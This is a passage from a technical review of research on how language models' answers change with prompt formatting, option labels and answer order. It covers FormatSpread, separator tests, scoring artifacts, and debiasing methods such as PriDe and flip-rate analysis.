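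In a second experiment, models diagnosed cases written by clinicians. White space lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when they read the case as a single passage. Changes as different as capital letters and exclamation marks also lowered it, by 8.0 and 5.2 points. The losses are similar, as one would expect if the models were reacting to disruption in general rather than drawing a separate conclusion from each kind of change.

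Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) followed up in *The MedPerturb Dataset* by having 36 medical students answer the same three questions about 800 versions of medical cases, to compare their reactions with the models'. Changes of gender and tone altered the models' advice more than the students', so the models probably gave tone more weight than its medical relevance warranted. The students reacted more than the models when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary, but those conversions may have hidden or played down some of the facts. The experiment did not test white space.

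### People and models given the same prompt changes

If trained readers ignore a change, that is some evidence that it carries little information. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this more directly by giving human annotators and five open models the same instructions and the same modifications to them. The annotators did two tasks, rating how offensive a text was and identifying the emotion in it. Ten people answered each version of each item, while each model answered 100 times.

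The researchers measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the distribution under the original prompt, with 0 meaning no movement. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this is weak evidence that people are less stable, because a distribution based on ten answers is very noisy. The human figure was almost the same whatever the change, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for models, so the models' answers depended much more on which change the researchers had made. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this difference, because the researchers chose several of the changes for having especially large or small effects on the models.

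In statistical tests on the human answers, putting the labels in capitals had no detectable effect in either task, though it moved some models' offensiveness ratings considerably. Reversing the order of the labels shifted people's offensiveness ratings, but shuffling the emotion labels had no detectable effect. This fits the survey research, since offensiveness labels form a scale with a natural direction and emotion labels do not. The shift in offensiveness ratings could also reflect limited effort, if some annotators favored whichever end of the scale came first.

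A misspelled label also shifted human answers in the emotion task, so a typo can matter to people when it appears in the answers they choose from. Asking annotators to be careful with their answers showed the opposite pattern from the capitals. It changed how people identified emotions but had little effect on any of the models. The effect on people was barely statistically significant, and with nine comparisons in each task it could be a coincidence.

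### From an extra space to a user's own list

The list below ranks common changes roughly from least to most revealing. The ranking is partly a judgement, because it depends on why people usually make each change.

1. An extra space between words could reveal a slip of the thumb. It is no evidence about the answer or the user's aims.
2. A random swap of option labels, such as 1 to 4 in place of A to D, might make a question look more or less like an exam. As long as the options stay in the same order, it says nothing about which one is right or which one the user prefers.
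3. Capital letters on option labels seem to mean little to human readers. A whole message in capitals could indicate urgency, or just a key that the writer forgot to release.
4. Typos and broken words can be evidence about the writer's language skills or device. They may justify a simpler reply or a request for clarification, but seldom a different view of the facts. If there are many of them, they can also make the message ambiguous.
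5. Shuffling an unordered list reveals nothing to a reader who knows that software did it. A reader who doesn't know may assume that a person chose the order, and look for a reason.
6. A blank line within a list of answers, or a change in the order of a rating scale, can affect what the options appear to mean. A sensible reader may answer differently because the question now seems different.
7. An answer's position in a quiz that someone wrote by hand can be substantial evidence that it is right. It reveals nothing about what the user hopes to hear.
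8. The order in which a user lists their own options could reveal a preference. Someone deciding between two job offers may mention the more attractive one first, much as exam writers seem to list the more plausible wrong answers first. An adviser who gives that offer slightly more weight could be inferring what the user wants, so this change is a poor choice for a baseline.

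## Spacing, separators and capital letters

An extra space, a new separator or a heading in capitals adds almost no information to a prompt, yet such changes had large effects on the language models of 2023. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects with FormatSpread, a program that generates many layouts of the same prompt and searches for the ones that give a model its best and worst accuracy.

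### How FormatSpread works

FormatSpread starts from a grammar, a set of rules for building layouts. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can put the descriptor in capitals or lower case, change the separator, and change what stands between one field and the next. If the prompt lists answer options, it can also change their labels from letters to Roman numerals, or the brackets around them from round to square. For example, these are two layouts of one prompt:

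```
Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]
```

```
PASSAGE - [text]
ANSWER - [text]
```

Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. The grammar never replaces a word with a synonym. It also excludes combinations that few people would type, such as a line break after every descriptor but only a space between the fields.

The spread is the difference between a model's accuracy with its best layout and with its worst:

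$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i, \mathcal{D})$$

Here $p_i$ is one of the layouts, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of questions and $m$ is accuracy. A model that gets 62 per cent right with its best layout and 50 per cent with its worst has a spread of 12 points.

Testing every layout on every question is expensive. With 320 layouts and 1,000 questions, a model would have to answer 320,000 times. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. It keeps a tally of right and wrong answers for each layout. In each round it draws a plausible accuracy for every layout at random, given the tally so far:

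$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

$S_i$ is the number of correct answers out of $N_i$ with layout $i$, while $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ represent the researchers' initial assumptions. The program then tries the layout with the highest draw on a fresh batch of questions. A layout with few trials has a wide range of plausible accuracies, so the program sometimes tries it again, but it seldom returns to one that has clearly done badly. The program uses half of the budget to find the best layout and half to find the worst. With 51,200 answers, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the budget was split evenly across layouts.

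### Spreads in the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and five open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. They used 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and the rest classification, and put one or five worked examples in each prompt. With a random sample of 10 layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. (The number in such a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

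A spread cannot shrink as researchers add layouts, so spreads from studies with different numbers of layouts are hard to compare. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 layouts to 20 would increase the spread by at least 5 points in about 17 per cent of tasks. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though the two figures come from different readouts.

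Some of the largest effects came from tiny changes. In a task that asked which of four types of stereotype a passage contained, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's errors with the colons were systematic. It may have given nearly every passage the same wrong label. In another task, changing the descriptors from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61 to 71 per cent, but in a third the same change lowered it from 44 to 37 per cent.

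The effect of a change also depended on the rest of the layout. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, the rate expected by chance. Some separators gave higher accuracy than others across many layouts of the same task, but capitalization had no such consistent effect.

Across layouts, one model's accuracy correlated only weakly with another's. If a dash carried useful information about the task, capable models should tend to respond to it in similar ways, so inference from the layout is an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. The weak correlation also makes it risky to compare models using a single layout. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other model would win by at least 2 points with a different layout.

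### One character between examples

An even smaller change can matter. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next, trying 30 characters such as a line break, a comma and a hash sign. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and CommonsenseQA. The spreads, in percentage points, were:

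| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Some of these spreads depend on a single character with an unusual score. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2-9B scored 65 per cent with a question mark but between 79 and 81 per cent with each of the other 29 characters. Without the question mark, its spread would be 2.4 points instead of 16.4. On ARC-Challenge, the same model scored 70 per cent with a line break and between 59 and 62 per cent with each of the others.

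Adding a question mark may not be an information-free change. In these prompts it comes straight after an example's answer, so "Answer: B" becomes "Answer: B?", which reads like doubt about the answer. The question mark produced the lowest accuracy in 6 of the study's 13 combinations of model and benchmark, including a test of GPT-4o. A character such as "&" instead runs one example into the next, which makes it harder to see where the answer ends.

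Llama-3.1-8B seems to have had trouble separating the examples. When it had to look up a key in a list of examples, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the character used to separate them. Line breaks increased the model's attention to the correct key by 25 per cent compared with spaces. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text.) This points to a difficulty in reading the prompt rather than in guessing what the user wants.

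Even a small model can have a narrow spread. After Su and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instructions and answers, its spread was about 1 point on MMLU and 2 on each of the other benchmarks. Training on prompts with randomly varied separators did not reduce the MMLU spread further.

### Larger and more recent models

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) repeated the FormatSpread test with newer models and 52 tasks from the same collection. On a subset of 10 tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Two large models had much lower averages, 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, although both had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

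The researchers attribute this to scale, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were also trained differently from the small models. Within the Llama 3.1 family, Su and colleagues found that the 70B model was about as sensitive as the 8B model on MMLU and more sensitive on CommonsenseQA.

Seleznyov and colleagues mainly compared ways of reducing the effect. The most successful was batch calibration, which estimates a model's average preference for each answer label over a batch of questions and subtracts it. It significantly reduced the spread in six of eight small models. This suggests that much of the effect of a new layout comes from shifting the model's preference for some labels over others, whatever the question. The method assumes that the labels are about equally common, and its accuracy fell more than the other methods' did when one label was correct 90 per cent of the time. Further training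 on varied layouts reduced the spread in only one of the eight models.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 along with six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They made many kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including typos, missing words, extra spaces and paraphrases. They then divided the variation in a model's results into two parts:

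$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D])}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{between versions of a question}}$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to the variance between versions. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and a quarter wrong, and gets each remaining question right in half of its versions. The total variance is 0.234, of which 0.0625, or 27 per cent, comes from differences between versions.

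In Brittlebench, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits because they include any run-to-run noise. They also include the effects of changes that are not purely formatting, such as typos and added personas.

Adding five spaces, line breaks or quotation marks to each end of the question had little effect on the two commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 76.8 and 80.1 per cent with this padding, compared with 78.6 without it, and GPT-5 scored between 73.2 and 74.8, compared with 74.0. Spaces around punctuation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points but lowered GPT-5's by 3.7. The quotation marks alone lowered the open models' scores by between 4.6 points (Qwen3-32B) and 21.6 points (Llama-3.1-8B).

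Another change inserted up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, often in the middle of a word. It lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 4.5 points, but it was much more disruptive than an ordinary formatting difference.

Asking a model to reason before answering made little difference to its sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, missing words and extra spaces, which lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its results may overstate its sensitivity in normal use. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones could be more stable.

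### How scoring can exaggerate the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities of the answer options. Hua and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

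With the usual method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

Three students checked 600 replies per benchmark, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's on the multiple-choice questions, so the judge was not simply being lenient. Older models showed the same pattern. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which belongs to one of the model families in the FormatSpread study, fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. Scoring may therefore explain part of the FormatSpread result, though nobody has rescored those tasks to measure how much.

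The usual method can fail when the template asks for a reply that does not begin with a label, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". Gemma-2's lowest score, 25 per cent, is what random guessing would produce.

The probability method works much better when the prompt contains worked examples with answers in the expected form. Seleznyov and colleagues used two examples per prompt. Gemma 2 9B's standard deviation across layouts was only about 1.5 points when they ranked the valid answers by probability, but about 16 points when they required its written answer to match the correct one exactly. All eight small models varied more with exact matching. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that generating text makes models more sensitive to format, but given Hua and colleagues' results, exact matching probably accounts for much of the difference. *My Answer is C* did not require such exact wording,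 and it found written answers more stable than first-token probabilities.

Scoring problems probably affect other large figures too. In Su and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 79 per cent on MMLU with an "@" between examples and 33 per cent with a question mark, a larger spread than for any open model on that benchmark. The researchers could not obtain GPT-4o's token probabilities, so they used a program to extract answers from its replies. Their first program misread the replies, so they wrote another, which may also have missed some answers.

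In Brittlebench, the scoring program accepted only a letter inside a specified tag. When the prompts included worked examples, quotation marks around the question reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33 to 11 per cent. Guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25 per cent, so many replies probably had no answer in the right place. This is a failure for a company whose software reads the replies automatically, but it does not show that the model chose different answers.

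### What a stable average can hide

Good scoring makes average accuracy look stable, but individual answers can still change. If a new template makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same.

This happens in Hua and colleagues' own data. They measured how often a model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12, which they call perfect agreement. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where judged accuracy barely moved, the figure was 86 per cent, so 7 of the 50 questions in the sample switched between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it was 52 per cent. Even these figures may overstate consistency, because a model that is wrong with all 12 templates counts as in perfect agreement even if its wrong answers differ.

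Requiring all 12 templates to agree is a strict test, however, and a comparison of two templates would find fewer differences. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa ($\kappa$), a measure of agreement that is 1 if the results always match and 0 if they match no more often than chance. For right and wrong answers, the share of questions on which two templates disagree is approximately:

$$(1 - \kappa) \times 2p(1 - p)$$

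where $p$ is the model's accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, $\kappa$ was 0.77 and accuracy was about 0.90, so two templates would disagree on about 4 per cent of questions. On GPQA Diamond, $\kappa$ was 0.67. Since $2p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.5, the disagreement there was at most about 16 per cent.

Changes like these can also create a spread by themselves. Suppose that switching between any two layouts changes whether the model is right on 100 of 1,000 questions, and that a change from right to wrong is as likely as the reverse. No layout is better than any other, but the highest of ten scores would still exceed the lowest by about 2 points on average. A spread of 3 points, like GPT-4.1's, could therefore come mostly from scattered changes to individual answers, with no layout being much better than the rest.

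Hua and colleagues' templates also differ in more than format. One includes the instruction to "evaluate the choices", another has a question about which answer the model prefers, and several use numbers instead of letters as labels. Average accuracy stayed stable despite these differences, which is reassuring because a change of punctuation alone would presumably have mattered less. But we can't tell from the study how many answers changed because of layout and how many because of wording.

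### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Vague prompts can also inflate sensitivity. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts, such as an exam question followed only by "Everything points to", with prompts that state the task and list the allowed answers. They wrote ten prompts of each kind for MMLU, for classifying film reviews and for classifying news articles, and tested six models from the Llama family.

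On MMLU, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the minimal prompts and 0.6 across the clear ones. Its average accuracy rose from 44 per cent with minimal prompts to 57 per cent with clear ones. With minimal prompts, the answer labels often had tiny probabilities. For news articles, this model gave each of the four labels a probability below 0.0003, so ranking them would mean comparing words that the model was very unlikely to write.

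Llama-3.2-3B classified 83 per cent of film reviews correctly with minimal prompts, even though it gave the labels probabilities of only about 0.4 per cent. Pecher and colleagues' suggestion that rankings of such improbable labels are close to random is therefore too strong as a general claim.

Clear instructions did not always help. For the same model and task, the standard deviation rose from 5.1 points with minimal prompts to 11.9 with clear ones, and clear prompts also did worse on news articles. Adding two worked examples per label helped more consistently. With minimal prompts, the examples reduced the MMLU standard deviation of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 20.7 points to 2.4.

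The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the models' internal activity. For the Llama 3 models, classifiers using activity from the middle of the network worked almost as well with minimal prompts as with clear ones. The models seem to have had the information they needed but failed to turn it into a usable answer in the last stages of processing. This is a mild form of instability, since the answer may have been fairly settled.

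However, vague instructions cannot explain most of the layout effects. Pecher and colleagues count FormatSpread among the studies that used underspecified prompts, but its prompts included each task's instructions and at least one worked example. Seleznyov and colleagues used two examples. The prompts Pecher and colleagues compared also differ in wording, so their results do not directly show how clear instructions affect a model's response to a bracket or a space.

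Su and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added a line to the prompt specifying which character separated the examples. Average accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, by as much as 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA. But the spread in accuracy across separators did not reliably shrink. On MMLU it fell from 23.5 to 15.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed for the two Llama models. On CommonsenseQA it rose from 29 to 46 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

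### The size of the remaining effect

The best evidence on small models comes from Seleznyov and colleagues' probability rankings. Their prompts contained worked examples and differed only in layout and labels, and the scoring did not depend on how the model phrased its answer. The eight models' accuracies had standard deviations of about 1.5 to 4.5 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, that implies a difference of roughly 5 to 14 points between the best and worst of ten layouts. This is far smaller than the 76 points FormatSpread is known for, but large enough to change which of two similar models looks better.

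For the large models of 2025, the remaining effect on average accuracy is usually a few points. Average spreads were 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3. These spreads probably come from exact matching of written answers, so better scoring might reduce them further. In the padding results, the best and worst prompts differed by 1.6 points for GPT-5 and 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. Particular tasks and changes can still have larger effects, and Seleznyov and colleagues found spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

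The flip rate is harder to estimate, but it matters more for a comparison with framing effects, which are also changes of answer. None of these studies combined layout-only changes, careful reading of the replies and repeated runs to measure it. The closest estimates, derived from Hua and colleagues' data, are about 4 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions and at most 16 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions for a pair of templates. These may be too high for layout alone, because the templates also changed the wording, or too low, because they leave out switches from one wrong answer to another.

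## Option labels and answer position

Researchers have measured flips more directly for answer order than for layout. But an ordinary shuffle changes each answer's label and position together, so it cannot show whether a model that keeps choosing A is biased toward the letter or toward the first position.

### Telling a letter from a place

The main experiments that separate the effect of option labels from that of answer position used models from 2023, and their results may not hold for current ones. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, including GPT-3.5 and the first two LLaMA families. They first moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. LLaMA-30B scored 53 per cent with the original order, 68 per cent when the correct answer was always A, and 41 per cent when it was always D.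 The instruction-trained Falcon-40B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38 per cent at A and 69 per cent at D.

To separate the effect of the letters from that of position, the researchers then either shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, or removed them and had the model choose an answer by its text. They calculated how often the model was right when each letter was the correct answer, and used the standard deviation of those figures to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the normal list and 5.1 with shuffled letters, where the bias followed the letters to their new positions. It fell to 1.0 when the letters were removed.

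The results were less clear for other models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced lean without letters, and the lean of two LLaMA-2 models increased slightly on MMLU. Removing the letters also meant that, for the open models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole answers instead of single letters, and this change may account for some of the difference.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated letters from places without removing anything. They asked each question in its original form and in one of three reversed forms:

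```
Original:            A. Venus   B. Mercury   C. Mars      D. Earth
Letters reversed:    D. Venus   C. Mercury   B. Mars      A. Earth
Places reversed:     D. Earth   C. Mars      B. Mercury   A. Venus
Both changed:        A. Earth   B. Mars      C. Mercury   D. Venus
```

A model that always picks the letter A changes its answer when the letters are reversed, because A now belongs to Earth. It doesn't change its answer when the places are reversed, because each answer keeps its letter. A model that always picks the first option does the opposite. Both models change their answers in the last form, the usual way to reorder a list.

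These are some of the flip rates, in per cent. Winogrande is a benchmark of sentences, each with a blank and two possible words to fill it.

| Model and benchmark | Letters reversed | Places reversed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini Pro, MMLU | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Winogrande | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
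| LLaMA-2-13B, Winogrande | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |

The two LLaMA-2 models have equally poor results in the last column, but the smaller one chose answers by position and the larger one by option letter. PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to position than to letter in 17 of 18 comparisons.

For GPT-3.5, this seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who traced most of its bias to the letters. However, the studies used different versions of the model and different measures. Flips that favor the top of the list on one question and the bottom on another cancel out in a measure of bias, but a flip rate counts them all. GPT-3.5's answers may have been consistently biased toward certain letters, while position affected them more strongly but less consistently.

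Either kind of preference looks much more like a habit than a reasonable inference from how people write quizzes. Most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested did choose B or C more often than those letters were correct, which resembles quiz writers' tendency to put the right answer in the middle. But Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within a model family, even among models trained on the same text. They also told GPT-3.5 that the options had been randomly shuffled, which should have stopped it from using their order as a clue, but its preference on MMLU rose from 5.5 points to 6.1.

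In more recent models, an option's position may matter more than its label. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. The models tended to avoid the first position, and replacing the labels with Cyrillic letters or digits made essentially no difference. This shows how models choose when they have little other information, which may not be how they choose when they can see the question.

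One older model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, did the reverse and answered A on 92 per cent of the items. It scored 29 per cent, beating chance only because A was correct slightly more often than the other letters. Ovcharov guarded against this by placing the correct answer in each slot in turn. A model that ignores the content must then average 25 per cent over the four runs, whichever letter it prefers, so any score above that comes from using the content.

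### Estimating a preference and dividing it out

If a model's preference for each label is roughly the same from question to question, a researcher can estimate it and remove it. Zheng and colleagues call their method PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label is proportional to the product of two terms, a prior preference for the label $d_i$ and a belief about the answer beside it:

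$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{answer beside } d_i)$$

The researcher asks the same question several times, rotating the answers so that each one appears beside each label once. For any label, the average of the logarithms then contains every answer's belief term exactly once. That part is the same for all labels, so the differences that remain are due to the prior:

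$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rotations}} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) = \log P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose a model assigns Mercury a probability of 0.6 and Venus 0.4 based on content alone, but favors the label A over B by 0.7 to 0.3. With Venus at A and Mercury at B, the products are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the model gives A a probability of 0.61 and answers Venus. With the answers swapped, A gets 0.78 and the model answers Mercury. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.69 for A and 0.29 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.7 and 0.3, which is the model's prior for the labels. Dividing the probabilities from the first order by this prior gives 0.61/0.7 for Venus and 0.39/0.3 for Mercury, or 0.4 and 0.6 after scaling. With this correction, the model answers Mercury in either order.

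PriDe estimates the prior from a small sample of questions, such as 5 per cent, without needing the correct answers, and applies the average to the rest. The prior also includes any preference for answer position, because the labels stay in their usual order. In the 20 older models, the correction mostly changed answers that originally had low probability, usually to one of the model's original top two choices.

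### Questions on which the model is torn

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) conjectured that order effects arise only when the model is uncertain between its top few answers and some arrangement of the options favors one of them.

Researchers tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, by looking for the best and worst order of answer options for each question. On a logic task, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders was 13 points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT. These gaps are much larger than a single reordering would produce, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose each order.

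The researchers' evidence for uncertainty was indirect because they had no access to the models' probabilities. More than 60 per cent of the questions that flipped for GPT-4 also flipped for InstructGPT, and many had two similar answers, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the output was yes for over 94 per cent of the questions that flipped. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for questions that did not flip.

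Two studies from October 2026 have better evidence. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two answers under the original order. When a random question whose answer changed with reordering was paired with a random one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap about 85 per cent of the time. The figure was 76 per cent when the comparison was limited to questions that the model got wrong in every order, pairing those where it switched between wrong answers with those where it kept the same one. The result is therefore not simply due to answers changing more often on hard questions.

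In one of their examples of such a question, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three, it gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the rest went to the option at A. The model clearly had some idea of the answer, but its preference for A outweighed it.

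The gap between the top two answers might itself depend on the order, so Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured certainty without showing the model a list. They asked Qwen3-8B a separate yes-or-no question about each option and scaled the results to add up to 1. They then shuffled lists of 20 options. More than a third of answers flipped when the top option's scaled probability was below 0.8, compared with 7 per cent when it was at least 0.999. A user could not have seen this difference from the model's ordinary answers, because the model's average probability for its chosen answer was 93 per cent or more in every group when it saw the full list.

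Longer lists of options made the model less certain and its answers less stable. When it sorted customers' messages to a bank, the flip rate rose from 4.7 per cent with two options to 17.0 per cent with 20.

The second half of the conjecture needs revising. In over 90 per cent of flips, the old or new answer was among the model's top three, as the conjecture predicts. But when Huang and colleagues kept those three options in place, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17, 15.3 per cent of answers still flipped. The figure was 14.0 per cent when they shuffled only the top three and 17.8 per cent when they shuffled all 20. A preference for certain letters or positions cannot explain flips among options that never moved. There is a hint of this in the older data too. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka fixed GPT-4's top two options and reordered the rest, 23 per cent of the original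 gap remained on CommonsenseQA.

One possible explanation is that most language models can draw only on earlier text when they process a token. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) found that putting a reading passage after the options instead of before the question lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points across 21 models. Models that can use both earlier and later text, such as BERT, showed almost no difference. Within a list, the same restriction means that a model can use the first option when it processes the second, but not the third. Rearranging unlikely options could therefore change how the model represents the likely ones, for reasons unrelated to what the user wants. Neither study tested this directly.

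### Flip rate and positional skew

Many studies summarize order effects by how unevenly a model's answers are spread over the option letters. Ok and colleagues showed that this unevenness is the product of two quantities that can vary separately.

Suppose that a researcher asks every question $K$ times, once for each rotation of its $K$ options, so that each option appears once in every position. If a model sticks with one answer, its $K$ replies fall once on each letter, because the answer moves through all the positions. Stable questions therefore contribute an even share of $1/K$ to every letter. Let $F$ be the flip rate, here the share of questions on which the answer changes at least once, and let $g(r)$ be the share of replies to those questions that fall on letter $r$. The share of all replies that fall on $r$ is then:

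$$f(r) = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r)$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives:

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every letter's deviation from an even share is thus $F$ times its deviation among the questions that flip. The same must be true of the standard deviations across letters:

$$\underbrace{\text{SD}(f)}_{\text{pooled SD}} = \underbrace{F}_{\text{flip rate}} \times \underbrace{\text{SD}(g)}_{\text{positional skew}}$$

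All of these can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The equation is exact as long as every option appears equally often in every position.

Imagine two models that both give A 40 per cent of the time and B, C and D 20 per cent each:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 60% |
| Replies on A when the question flips | 100% | 50% |
| Replies on each of B, C and D when it flips | 0% | 16.7% |
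| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| Replies on A overall | 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% | 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40% |
| Pooled SD | 0.2 × 0.433 = 0.087 | 0.6 × 0.144 = 0.087 |

The second model changes its answer on three times as many questions as the first, even though the two look equally biased when only the letters are counted. Real models can differ in this way. Qwen2.5-72B on an easy test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a hard logic test had nearly the same pooled SD, but Qwen's came from a few strongly skewed flips and Llama's from many weakly skewed ones. A pooled score is therefore a poor baseline for framing effects, because it does not show how often answers changed.

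Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models, of up to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. The rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, so more accurate models tended to flip less often. The correlation between positional skew and accuracy was only −0.33.

Part of the first correlation follows from arithmetic. A question that flips must produce at least one wrong reply, so a model with four options and 95 per cent accuracy can flip on at most 20 per cent of questions. But this limit has no effect at accuracies of 75 per cent or less, where the correlation was still −0.88. A model's flip rate on a test that is easy for the model will therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on harder questions, or on choices with no correct answer.

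Flip rates also depend on how many orders the researcher tries. When a group of models answered under all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the four rotations alone. With just two orders, the rate would be lower still. A framing effect usually involves two versions of a prompt, so a fair comparison with one would use two orders.

On average, PriDe reduced the positional skew by about a third but hardly changed the flip rate, because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped. Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but in about two-fifths of those cases the model settled on a wrong answer. The two methods looked about equally good when judged by how much accuracy depended on the correct answer's position. PriDe reduced the accuracy range across positions from 16.7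 points to 9.6, and the other method reduced it to 8.2.

### Position effects in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the correct answer from A to D on models from 2025 and 2026. The table shows how much each model's MMLU accuracy differed, in percentage points, between its best and worst positions. In the first column, the models answered directly. In the others, they were prompted to think step by step, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off.

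| Model | English, direct | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
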